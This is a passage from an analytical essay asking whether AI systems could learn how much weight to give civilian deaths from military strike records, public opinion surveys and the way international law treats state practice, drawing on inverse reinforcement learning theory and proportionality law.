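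Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail an account of human error needs. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, people who had just seen an irrelevant high number offered more money for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of shoppers would have to include both facts. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it were false, the reversed explanation would still be about as short as the sensible one.

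Guessing could also be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a machine has no information about the real goals, any choice it makes would be at least half as bad as the worst mistake available under some possible goals. A machine that advised on strikes without that information would have no safe default.

Nobody believes any of the explanations in the table, but the reasons for rejecting them come from what we already think about people, not from the strike records.

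### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

A normative assumption is an assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error. One example is that commanders prefer fewer civilian deaths if the military gain is the same. Most people would accept this for most armies, and it rules out the reversed explanation. But a system cannot learn it from strikes alone, because the reversed explanation fits every strike equally well.

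People often infer each other's goals correctly from behaviour, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Armstrong replies in a blog post, *Is my result wrong?*, that people can do this because evolution has given them similar mental machinery for interpreting one another. Two observers of a third person reach similar conclusions because they start with similar assumptions. The theorem applies to them too, but they have already made the assumptions it requires.

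That answer is less reassuring for war than for ordinary life. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People on opposite sides of a war can likewise disagree about whether a strike killed civilians by mistake or on purpose. If the designers of a system belong to one side, the assumptions they share as common sense may seem like propaganda to the other.

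Asking commanders what they value and believing their answers requires treating speech as sincere, which is a normative assumption, as Armstrong explains in another post, *Normative assumptions*. People lie, mislead and misunderstand themselves. Designers could train a system to detect lies using a database of known ones, but someone would have to label the database, so the system would rely on the labelers' statements instead.

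The same post suggests a narrower assumption, that people's stated regret is accurate, and distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision. When CENTCOM acknowledged the death at the Mosul bank, it expressed deep regret but maintained that the strike was lawful. A system that took this at face value would conclude that the Americans had not wanted the death but would make the same decision again. It would then have evidence that λ is above zero, but none that the strike was an error by the commanders' own standards. A system that treated the regret as public relations would not learn that the death was unwanted or that the commanders would decide the same way again.

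Emotions raise the same question. Armstrong compares a buyer who changes an offer after hearing a random number, after being insulted or complimented by the seller, and when the exchange, insults included, will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first change a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. These distinctions come from our view of what people may reasonably care about, not from anything in the buyer's behaviour.

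Israel's orders of October 2023, which the high command tightened from November, are a much harder case of this kind. One designer might think shock and anger shaped the first orders, and take the later rules as closer to what the generals valued. Another might think the generals' values were clearest when the threat was greatest. The two designers would give the system different values from the same records, and further orders would not show which of them was right.

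Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarises a paper he wrote with Rebecca Gorman on the risk that systems trained on human behaviour will mistake irrationality for values and then pursue it. For example, a targeting tool trained on the decisions of officers who habitually underestimated how many people were at home could treat their carelessness as a preference and act on it.

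### When the model of the commander is slightly wrong

Designers who have made reasonable normative assumptions still need a specific model of how commanders choose, and that model will be wrong in places. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of such errors. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred values.

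Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system which assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank all courses of action correctly. It can even be wrong about the pattern of mistakes and still identify the best options, as long as people choose those more often than any others. A system that assumes people always choose the best option lacks this robustness, and in the strike model a single irrational refusal would be enough to mislead it. Noisy rationality is therefore the better starting assumption, though it fails if commanders are biased enough to choose a worse option most of the time.

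Other errors are much more serious. A later paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between the inferred goals and the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. If the system is even slightly wrong about what actions lead to, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, where the two sets of goals are nearly unrelated. A system makes this kind of error when it assumes that a commander expected the deaths that actually occurred. The same result holds if the system misjudges how heavily people discount the future, which would matter for a target like the Mosul bank, where most of the gain came later.

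These worst-case results apply when the real goals could be almost anything. The strike model has only one unknown weight, so its errors are more limited. If the commander expected five deaths and the system assumes four, λ comes out as 2.5 instead of 2, which is 25% too high. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible goals may avoid some of their results, but they add that the real goals must then be among those allowed. A commander who gives extra weight to children, or who minds the first death more than the fiftieth, does not fit M − λC for any λ.

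### What better data could do

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data could be enough to infer people's values. For strikes, four assumptions seem plausible: commanders prefer more military gain to less, prefer fewer civilian deaths to more, broadly believe their staff's estimates, and choose the better option more often than the worse one.

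Under these assumptions, a few decisions can narrow the range of λ. Suppose, again with invented figures and ignoring noise, that a commander refuses a strike worth 10 points that would kill five people. Then λ is at least 2. If the same commander approves a strike worth 30 points that would kill 10, λ is at most 3. Without the refusal, the system could only place λ between 0 and 3. Real decisions are noisy, so a system would need many cases near the limit to narrow the range in the same way.

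M and C must also vary somewhat independently across the cases. If an army's most valuable targets are usually in crowded districts, M and C rise together and the system will struggle to separate their effects. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had this problem in their road simulation, where different values often favoured the same route. The ideal evidence would be several decisions about similar targets with different numbers of people nearby. The American estimation method already produces something close to this, since analysts estimate casualties for the same building by day and by night.

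Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a very similar problem. They give each agent its own goals and a weight on the welfare of others, which is negative for agents that want to harm others, zero for selfish agents and positive for altruists. Watching one group leaves the agents' own goals ambiguous, even when each agent's level of altruism is already known. Watching agents in several different groups can resolve the ambiguity, and in the best case three groups are enough. In simulated games, including one about antisocial chefs who share a kitchen, the method recovered both the goals and the altruism. Trying to make agents more altruistic without first separating their goals from their altruism could produce hostile behaviour.

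The result is encouraging, but it assumes that an agent gives the same weight to everyone's welfare, which is less plausible in war. Commanders may give more weight to their own citizens or allies than to people on the enemy's side, even though the law forbids it. A λ learned from strikes near friendly villages would then be too high for strikes near hostile ones.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that, under certain modelling assumptions, researchers can infer people's beliefs as well as their preferences from choices alone, and they apply the method to women's decisions about paid work. Obtaining the commander's expectations directly would be safer. A written estimate from before the strike would show whether the expected toll was one or five, and so which row of the earlier table was closest to the truth.

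Records of how commanders reached a decision would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win it because she hopes to seduce him. The call fits either of these opposite goals, since she may think her cards are better or infer from Bob's confidence that his are. An observer who could see her reasoning would know her goal from whether she was working out the odds or studying Bob. Minutes of a targeting meeting could likewise show which goals led to a strike, provided the words and estimates in them mean what they appear to mean.

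A serious attempt would need at least the following:

| Data | What it would establish | Available to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty estimates from before each strike | C as the commander saw it | The American method is public, but estimates for individual strikes rarely are |
| Assessments of each target's value | M, on a scale common to all cases | No, and armies have no agreed scale |
| Strikes that commanders refused or staff withdrew | A lower limit on λ | Almost never, apart from a few recollections |
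| Other weapons, times and targets available | The real set of options | Rarely |
| The cut-off in force and who decided | Whether a refusal reflected values or lack of authority | Usually classified, with some leaks and old documents |
| Actual deaths, matched to the estimates | Whether commanders had reason to trust the estimates | Tolls are often public but disputed, and the estimates are missing |

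Records of refused strikes are probably the most valuable item on the list and the hardest to collect. Even a complete archive would omit the strikes that officers never proposed, so an army whose officers rule out the worst strikes before proposing them would look more permissive than it is.

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) did a similar calculation for soldiers. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, they used restricted American data to estimate how much the Army spent for each life it saved by replacing light vehicles with better-protected ones. For infantry units, the cost was between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life, and their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million. In administrative and support units, the new vehicles saved no lives. It seems far more likely that the Army expected the armour to save some of these soldiers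 than that it placed unlimited value on their lives, as the spending alone would imply. So even with restricted data and costs in dollars, the researchers could not have inferred how much the Army valued soldiers' lives without knowing how many it expected the vehicles to save.

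## Do a state's military decisions express its people's values?

If researchers obtained the secret records and worked out λ, the weight that commanders gave to each civilian death, they would learn something about the people who approved the strikes, but not whether the public agreed with them. An election, a government, a chain of command, military lawyers and an aircrew all stand between voters and a strike, and each can cause the decision to differ from what voters value.

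### From the voter to the strike

openDemocracy's *Use of force, American public and ethics of war* describes the public as an important influence on policy, at least in democracies. But elections usually come after the strikes, and they cover every other issue too. Missiles hit the school in Minab in February 2026, and Americans did not vote in the midterms until November. According to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026), the Iran campaign was one of the issues that cost Republicans both chambers of Congress.

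A vote against the government could have come from anger about petrol prices or about the school, so it doesn't show that voters were punishing the government for killing Iranians. In *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026), a May poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, 79% said the war had affected the cost of living.

A government can also fight a war that most citizens oppose. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Daniller, 2026) reports that in March, most Americans called striking Iran the wrong decision. By October, 65% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the campaign and 33% approved, according to *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (Hartig, 2026). The March result is better evidence that most citizens opposed the war, because some people who disapprove of how a president handles a war want him to fight it harder.

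Voters also need information that governments often withhold. *Just one in three Americans back Iran war* (Erickson and Lange, 2026) reports that 69% thought Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals. People who don't know what a war is for can't judge how many deaths it would justify. Israeli voters had no say over the limit of 20 civilians per strike, which the high command set in a secret internal order.

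Disclosure can change public opinion quickly. Support for the Iraq War fell sharply after CBS broadcast photographs in 2004 of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. The photographs did not concern air strikes, but the drop suggests that some earlier support had depended on people not knowing about such abuse.

Alliances can also make a decision a poor guide to public values, because a government may join a campaign, or hold back, mainly to satisfy a partner. They affect what the public wants as well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* describes research in which news of civilian casualties increased Americans' support for involvement in a conflict only when the victims came from allied countries.

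Once a war begins, American regional commanders control the war plan. Their decisions may reflect concern for their careers as well as their values. An officer may have to explain why a target escaped after refusing a strike, or face an inquiry after approving one that kills a family. Hegseth's attack on "overbearing" rules of engagement could have changed which outcome an ambitious officer feared more without changing how much the officer cared about civilians.

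Military lawyers then check targets against the law, not against public opinion. The lawyer who objected to striking Mullah Omar's companions in 2001 applied a rule that many voters would not have known. Dill and Schubiger's *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* describes a 2017 survey of Americans in which 45% knew that the laws of war existed but not what they required, and another 22% had never heard of them.

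Operators may have to act without knowing who is near the target. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, ran five experiments with 2,204 people about a pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy target but would also kill a bystander. About one in four Americans supported the strike if the bystander was a civilian, but 53% did if the bystander was unidentified, according to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent*. People seem to have assumed that an unidentified person was an enemy. Operators who make the same assumption could kill someone whom most voters would have spared had they known the person was a civilian.

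A military that puts its own soldiers' safety ahead of foreign civilians' may be acting in line with public values. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) calls the choice between protecting the two groups a critical strategic dilemma. Johns and Davies note that American and British strategists in Iraq and Afghanistan favoured air strikes, which reduced the risk to their troops but still endangered many foreign civilians. Experiments suggest that many citizens would also put their soldiers first, sometimes by a wider margin than the law permits.

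### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

Sagan and Valentino describe the best-known experiment in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In 2015, they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could continue with a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 more of them, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. The bombing described varied between groups of respondents.

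56% of respondents preferred a nuclear bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 67% preferred a conventional bombing that would kill the same number (Sagan and Valentino, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*). In a third version, the nuclear strike would kill two million. Respondents preferred the invasion to that strike (Preble 2017, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*), but 60% would still have approved of the strike (Stanford News 2017). Some of that 60% would therefore have supported the president in a decision they would not have made themselves.

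Bombing a city to kill its civilians is illegal, no matter how many soldiers it saves. A designer who suspected that commanders undervalue foreign civilians might use the public's views to correct for this. This evidence suggests that the system could then accept attacks that military lawyers would have stopped.

The 56% result does not mean, though, that respondents valued one American soldier's life as much as five Iranian civilians' lives. In another version, respondents could choose a peace deal that left Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader without political power and gave him immunity from prosecution. The deal would have avoided both the invasion and the bombing, so saving soldiers cannot explain why 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike, against 41.1% who chose the deal. Preble suggests a desire for vengeance, and some respondents' written explanations support this, including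 one that said Iranians "need to be taught a lesson". A system that left revenge out of its model would infer these respondents' values incorrectly.

### What happens when the question changes

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a central part of the experiment and varied the questions. They asked some respondents an open-ended question about what they would do as president. Most of these respondents rejected both the invasion and the bombing of the city and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. Over 80% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents first asked about law or ethics were much less likely to approve of the bombing.

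The replication casts doubt on 56% as a fixed measure of Americans' views. But an open question lets people avoid the dilemma, so their answers don't show what they would accept if negotiation had failed and the president told them that only two options remained. The 80% and 56% results may also be compatible. If one group had been asked both questions and answered in these proportions, at least 36% of them would have endorsed the principle and still preferred the nuclear strike. Stated norms and choices would then conflict within individual citizens as well as within states.

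Surveys can also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen tested in *Breaking Bad?* whether such experiments affect people's understanding of the law. Respondents were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal if asked after reading the Iran scenario than before. A system that learned the norm from the later answers would partly be learning the survey's effect on respondents.

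### Weighing several things at once

Dill and Schubiger tried to avoid the forced choice between soldiers and civilians. In August 2017 they showed 3,000 American adults pairs of attacks and pairs of war strategies against an invented country, Esor, and asked which of each pair they preferred. They varied the details at random and did not mention law or morality in the questions about attacks and strategies.

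Civilian deaths strongly affected people's choices between attacks that were described without mentioning any risk to American soldiers. People were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill about 2,000 civilians than one expected to kill at most two. They were only 20 points more likely to choose an attack that was crucial to victory than an insignificant one. They also preferred military targets to a civilian member of the government by 8 to 10 points. These preferences fit the legal duties to spare civilians and to aim only at military targets.

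The choices between strategies included American casualties, and the results differed. Raising foreign civilian casualties from 3,000 to three million reduced support by about 20 points, roughly the same as raising American military casualties from 200 to 20,000. That works out at about 150 foreign civilians for each American soldier, but this ratio is a poor estimate of λ. Three million was the highest of four civilian figures and 20,000 the second highest of four military ones, so people may have reacted more to "very high" and "fairly high" than to the actual numbers.

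Dill and Schubiger tested for proportionality by checking whether civilian deaths counted for less when an attack contributed more to victory, and they found no clear support for it. That test may be too strict. In the model M − λC, each death counts the same regardless of the target's value, but a commander who follows the model still accepts more deaths for a more valuable target. Respondents could therefore have weighed harm against advantage and still failed the test.

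Sagan and Valentino's *Not Just a War Theory* is consistent with this reading. Americans in that research were less willing to cause incidental deaths when the target was less valuable, and most would risk some American soldiers to save a larger number of foreign civilians. But their judgements strongly favoured American soldiers and interests. In an experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* about an invented operation in Afghanistan, Americans accepted incidental deaths of foreign civilians more readily than those of American civilians, a distinction the law doesn't allow a commander to make.

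Even where public preferences match the law, they may not be independent evidence for it. Dill and Schubiger suggest that people may have absorbed legal rules from public debate, although they did not test this. Inkstick describes a rival theory, by the scholar Roblin, that concern for foreign victims comes from innate moral intuitions. If Dill and Schubiger's explanation is right, a system that counted the treaty and the survey separately would count the same norm twice.

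### Differences between countries and parties

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear use or attacks on civilians. *Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports a survey experiment in four countries in which Israelis were the most willing, the French and Americans were roughly equal, and the British were the least willing. In each country a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, but support fell as incidental civilian deaths rose.

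The order is reversed among officers. The Israel Democracy Institute reported that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. The two studies asked different questions, so the reversal may not reflect a real difference between soldiers and civilians. But a system could rank the two countries either way, depending on whose answers it used and what they were asked. Dill writes in *Law and Survival in Israel and Palestine* that legality affects public support for force in other countries but not there.

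Citizens of the same country also disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, a news article by Petrova (2026), describes six studies that Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler (2025) published as *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*. In most of them, Israelis or Americans read about a country that was fighting in self-defence and planned to strike a military headquarters in a populated area, then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. The researchers also asked participants how many deaths they thought were unavoidable, which helps to separate moral judgements from assumptions about the battle.

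People on the right consistently accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, whether the enemy was real or invented and whether or not participants imagined belonging to the attacking country. The difference also appeared in a study conducted as the Israel-Hamas war began in 2023. It was related mainly to weaker concern on the right about harm and unfairness to individuals, not to stronger group loyalty. Telling participants that their political side accepted or opposed such deaths changed their beliefs about their side but not their own answers.

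The Institute for Global Affairs found a similar division during the real war with Iran. It reported that 55% of Americans said it would be morally unacceptable to strike power, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. That share was 82% among Democrats, while 51% of Republicans found such strikes acceptable. A single American value for a foreign civilian's life would therefore be misleading. If half the voters would accept no deaths to destroy a headquarters and half would accept 40, the average of 20 would match no voter's view, and a change of government could move policy from one extreme to the other without any voter changing their mind.

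### The people who could be killed

All these surveys asked citizens of countries that might carry out the strikes, not the people who might be killed. Records of strikes have the same omission, because they contain only the preferences of those who were able to strike. The couple who lived next to the Mosul bank made no decision that a system could use as data. Their being at home is not evidence that they accepted the risk, since they presumably did not know the bombs were coming.

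Civilians at risk from a strike would not necessarily refuse every one. If a militia held a town of 1,000 people and driving it out would kill 10 of them, some residents might accept a 1% risk of death to be free of it. Others might not, especially those who live next to its headquarters and face a much higher risk. Researchers would have to ask them, which is difficult under armed control, and the children could not give meaningful consent.

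Governments often assume they know whether local people will support an intervention. Before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Americans would be "greeted as liberators". *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) cites studies of people living through conflicts which suggest that local support for intervention varies, partly because residents know that military operations kill bystanders.

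Americans seem to care whether the people an intervention is meant to rescue consent to it. Dill, Myers and Schubiger asked 3,360 US citizens to judge 10 versions of an intervention to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing. Support rose when the minority consented, even when the intervention was expected to harm no one. Consent mattered about as much as the chance of success, but less than the expected harm to the minority and to bystanders. So even a system that learned only from Americans would have some reason to find out what people at risk want. But the experiment varied consent only for the people to be rescued. The scenarios included the expected harm to bystanders, but not whether the bystanders agreed to the intervention.

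### The authority of elected governments

Someone who favors learning values from state conduct could reply that citizens elect governments to make these decisions for them. Ministers and commanders have access to intelligence that voters lack, get advice from lawyers, and have to answer for the results. The experiments partly support this reply. If most people would choose to bomb a city when offered only two options, that is a good reason to leave targeting to institutions that must follow the law and look for a third option.

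However, the authority to decide is not evidence of what people value. A president with 33% support for his handling of a war may still have the legal power to order a strike, but the order does not express the values of the other two-thirds. The argument also gives little support to a system that learns from the conduct of governments nobody freely elected.

The larger difficulty is that voters can authorise a government to act only on their own behalf. They can agree to pay for a war and to put their own soldiers at risk. Iranian parents in Minab gave the US government no such authority. A government may have special duties to its own citizens, which could justify fighting to protect them even when foreign civilians will die. But those duties do not determine how many foreign deaths are acceptable, and the people who would die have no part in deciding that.

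Elected governments have also accepted limits on how they fight, including the proportionality rule. If a government's election is a reason for a designer to learn from what it does in war, it is also a reason to learn from the rules the government has accepted.

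## How does international law weigh conduct against statements?

A government that accepts the proportionality rule and also orders deadly strikes provides two kinds of evidence about its values. International lawyers have used both for much longer than AI researchers have, because they need them to identify customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. The United States and Israel never joined Additional Protocol I, so the proportionality rule binds them mainly as custom.

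A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and also accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*.

### What counts as practice

The International Law Commission, a subsidiary body of the UN General Assembly, codifies and develops international law. Its guidance on custom, the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), requires lawyers to look separately for a practice and for its acceptance as law, although one document, such as a court judgment, may be evidence of both. It describes acceptance without practice as "mere aspiration". A practice that states don't accept as law is only a habit, such as rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state.

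The Commission counts both what states do and what they say as practice, though some lawyers have argued that only actions count. A diplomatic protest is practice and so is military activity on the battlefield. Neither automatically outranks the other, and the weight of each depends on the circumstances. A considered statement by a senior official counts for more than a junior official's remark in the heat of the moment, and a state's practice may count for less if it is inconsistent. Conduct that goes against a state's interests is better evidence that the state feels bound. By that standard, an army that lets a valuable target escape to spare a family provides stronger evidence for the proportionality rule than one that spares a family near a worthless target.

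The same guidance applies to the casualty cut-offs that armed forces have set. The Commission cites a case about Norwegian waters in which the International Court of Justice refused to treat a ten-mile limit as general law, because some states had adopted it and others had chosen different limits. Casualty cut-offs also vary, from zero to 30 in American practice alone. A government can also cancel the legal effect of its conduct by stating that no rule requires it, and the Joint Chiefs did something similar when they warned against treating their estimation method as state practice. A lawyer would therefore conclude that there is no customary cut-off for civilian deaths.

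### Breaking a rule without changing it

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. An American reservation prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) they had to decide whether customary law banned the use of force. Both governments largely agreed that it did, but the judges held that the practice of states also had to confirm the rule.

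States often use force against each other, so it is not obvious how their practice could confirm a ban on force. In paragraph 186 of the judgment, the judges required only that states generally comply with the rule and generally treat contrary conduct as a breach rather than as a sign of a new rule. If a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by pleading an exception or justification within the rule, its defence serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails.

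The United States had pleaded self-defence, which is an exception to the ban. It had not claimed a legal right to intervene against governments because of their ideology, and the judges said they could not attribute to a state a legal view it had not expressed. They found that the United States had violated customary law, but they did not treat the violations as evidence against the law itself.

The judges faced a problem similar to the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors. A list of invasions is consistent with either a ban that states sometimes break or no ban at all. The judges chose between the two by looking at how states explained their conduct and how others responded to it.

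### Denying that a strike was disproportionate

Suppose a state bombs a rocket store and kills 40 civilians in the houses around it. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, what the state does next affects how the strike bears on the proportionality rule:

| The state's response | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| It admits that the attack was excessive and prosecutes the commander | Strong support, because the state treats the attack as a breach |
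| It claims that it expected only five deaths | Support, because the state accepts the test and disputes the facts |
| It claims that destroying the rockets justified 40 deaths | Support for the rule, but also for a permissive reading of "excessive" |
| It claims that no law limits incidental deaths | The rule weakens if enough other states agree |
| It makes no comment | Little effect, and other states' reactions matter more |

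States usually choose the second or third response. CENTCOM maintained that the strike on the Mosul bank was lawful, and the Pentagon claimed a strong record of compliance in the year its forces killed 153 civilians. Both claims are evidence that the United States accepts limits on incidental harm, though neither proves that the strikes were proportionate.

The third response, and the most troublesome, is the argument JURIST attributes to some Israeli officials that international humanitarian law can justify higher civilian casualties if the survival of the state is at stake. According to JURIST, some other governments seemed to agree. By appealing to the law, the officials confirmed that the rule exists, but their argument also supports a higher value for the missing coefficient k, or a much broader idea of advantage. If enough governments accepted the argument, the rule would permit more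 deaths even though nobody had rejected the rule itself.

The reasoning in *Nicaragua* is better at showing that a rule exists than at showing how strict it is. Self-defence is a fairly specific exception, and a state that pleads it has to point to an armed attack. But the ban on "excessive" civilian harm is so vague that a state can defend almost any strike on a military target as complying with it. Because such a defence is so easy to make, it is weak evidence of how many civilian deaths the state believes the law allows.

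Sincerity also matters less to a court than to a value learner. A government that cares nothing for foreign civilians may claim proportionality only to avoid sanctions. The claim still supports the rule, because the government has accepted proportionality as a standard by which others may judge it. But a value learner that believed the claim would be misled about what the government cares about.

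### The dispute over the Red Cross study

In 1995, an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations asked the ICRC to find out which rules of war were customary. The ICRC originally planned to study the conduct of armies as well as their instructions and manuals, leaders' statements, and the reactions of other states (ICRC, 1995). The work took nearly ten years. *Twenty years on* (Maritano, 2025) describes research teams in nearly 50 countries and archive work on nearly 40 conflicts. The study appeared in 2005 and listed 161 rules, including proportionality.

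Bellinger and Haynes (2007), two senior US government lawyers, objected in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* that the study gave too much weight to military manuals and other written material and too little to what armies did in operations. A manual may repeat a treaty that the state has joined, or set a policy stricter than the law. The United States, for instance, applies its manuals in civil wars as a matter of policy, without accepting that the law requires it to. Governments also vote for UN resolutions for reasons that have nothing to do with law. They also objected that the study tended to infer states' acceptance of a rule as law from their practice, instead of proving each separately.

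Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who co-wrote the study, replied in the same journal. His *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2007) pointed out that the study had examined operations, including American targeting in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War. But a description of operations cannot distinguish lawful conduct from violations. Armies bomb both military bases and civilian buildings, and we know that only the second is a violation because of what states say about it. Henckaerts therefore called verbal acts the "lens" for looking at operational practice. In his view, counting every atrocity as evidence against a rule would "let violators dictate the law".

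Henckaerts also defended the use of manuals. Armies train soldiers to follow them, so a single manual may represent many individual acts. It is also hard to count how often soldiers obey a prohibition, because nothing happens that anyone would record.

The Commission's conclusions, published 11 years later, support Henckaerts on the value of verbal acts and list military manuals as possible evidence of acceptance as law. But they support the Americans' view that acceptance must be proved separately, and that a state obeying a treaty because it has signed it is not accepting a customary rule.

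Neither side really disputed that the proportionality rule exists. It was not among the four rules that Bellinger and Haynes examined in detail, and Henckaerts noted that the United States had accepted the same principle by ratifying a treaty on mines and booby traps. The dispute matters more for what the rule means in combat, and on that question the American complaint about manuals is persuasive. Gillard found that most manuals only repeat the treaty's wording on proportionality, so outsiders would learn nothing about k even if an army followed its manual perfectly.

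It is also uncertain how closely soldiers follow their training. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, writes that researchers still have much to learn about whether training in the laws of war improves conduct. Henckaerts's claim that a manual stands for many acts may be right for simple prohibitions, such as the ban on blinding lasers, but it is much less convincing for judgements about how many deaths are excessive.

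### Whose practice counts for more?

Bellinger and Haynes also wanted to give more weight to "specially affected" states, meaning those with a distinctive history of taking part in armed conflict. Henckaerts answered that any state can become involved in armed conflict, so all have a legitimate interest in the rules.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* (2025) proposes a compromise in which every state's practice counts, but lawyers give more weight to states that have long experience of the relevant kind of operation and are open about their legal views, provided that several such states agree. Lawyers would then avoid declaring a rule universal when the states it most constrains reject it. Rewarding openness is sensible because outsiders can check an open state's claims against its conduct.

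But giving extra weight to experienced militaries would worsen a value learner's existing bias, since most public evidence about strike decisions already comes from the United States and Israel. The United Nations commentary suggests a fairer reading of "specially affected". According to the commentary, the term does not refer to power, and for foreign investment it covers both the countries that send the money and those that receive it. By the same logic, a state whose cities are bombed is as specially affected as the state that bombs them.

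### Practice that nobody can see

Secrecy limits both sides' methods. Articles of War's *Getting it right* warns that relying on documents can favour well-resourced states and underrepresent what happens in combat. Two researchers encountered this problem when they began a long-term study of how several states interpret and enforce proportionality. In 2012 they suggested that the rule may be weak less because of the concept itself than because of unnecessary military secrecy. They also found early evidence that some armed forces respond to disproportionate attacks with informal sanctions instead of criminal investigations. If an army quietly removes a commander over such an attack, it is treating the attack as a breach, but outsiders may think it has accepted the attack.

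The Commission holds that secret conduct cannot help to form custom until other states know about it, because custom depends on states reacting to one another. If a system that learns human values copied this method exactly, it would have to ignore classified casualty estimates, which would be among its best evidence.

### Can repeated breaches wear a rule away?

The protection that *Nicaragua* gives a rule depends on states continuing to treat violations as breaches of that rule. If violators stopped making excuses and other states stopped protesting, the same conduct could become evidence that the rule had changed. The Commission does not deal systematically with how rules end, but it accepts that a state's silence can be evidence of acceptance if the state knew about the practice, had time to respond and had reason to object.

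Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, has described this process as a strategy. "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it," he said, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. He added that a forbidden act becomes permissible if enough countries carry it out. His account leaves out half of the legal test, which is that other states must also accept the act as lawful. Their protests can prevent that acceptance.

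Several recent publications argue that the protection of civilians is eroding. The Geneva Academy, a research institute, surveyed 23 armed conflicts between July 2024 and December 2025. The survey estimates that hostilities killed well over 100,000 civilians in each of 2024 and 2025, and describes serious violations with "rampant impunity", according to Arab News' *International law at ‘breaking point’ amid ‘epidemic’ of conflicts*. Pressenza, a news agency, concludes from the same survey that violations are becoming normal. The impunity is more relevant to erosion than the death toll is. Some of the deaths may have been lawful, but punishing offenders is one of the clearest ways to treat an attack as a breach.

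Global Issues' *International Humanitarian Law is at Breaking Point* (2026) blames political choice more than gaps in legal knowledge. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, member states must refuse to export weapons where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use them for serious violations, but strategic interests often override the legal assessment. This makes other states' reactions harder to interpret as evidence, because a government may condemn a strike as a breach and then send more bombs as if it were not one.

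States still endorse the rules. In November 2026, more than 160 of them set out ways to strengthen respect for the law, according to ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). The following month, a conference in Jordan adopted ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026). It was issued on behalf of 133 states, which reaffirmed their commitment to making respect for the rules a political priority. Under *Nicaragua*, such declarations can't establish a rule without supporting practice. But they make it harder to argue that states have accepted the violations as lawful.

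So far, there is stronger evidence that the rule is widely violated than that the law has changed. States accused of disproportionate attacks still mostly claim they obeyed the rule. States seem more likely to gradually loosen what counts as "excessive" than to openly reject the rule, and such loosening would be harder to notice. To detect it, researchers would have to track which justifications other governments accept, as well as how often states say they support the rule.

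### Law and moral authority

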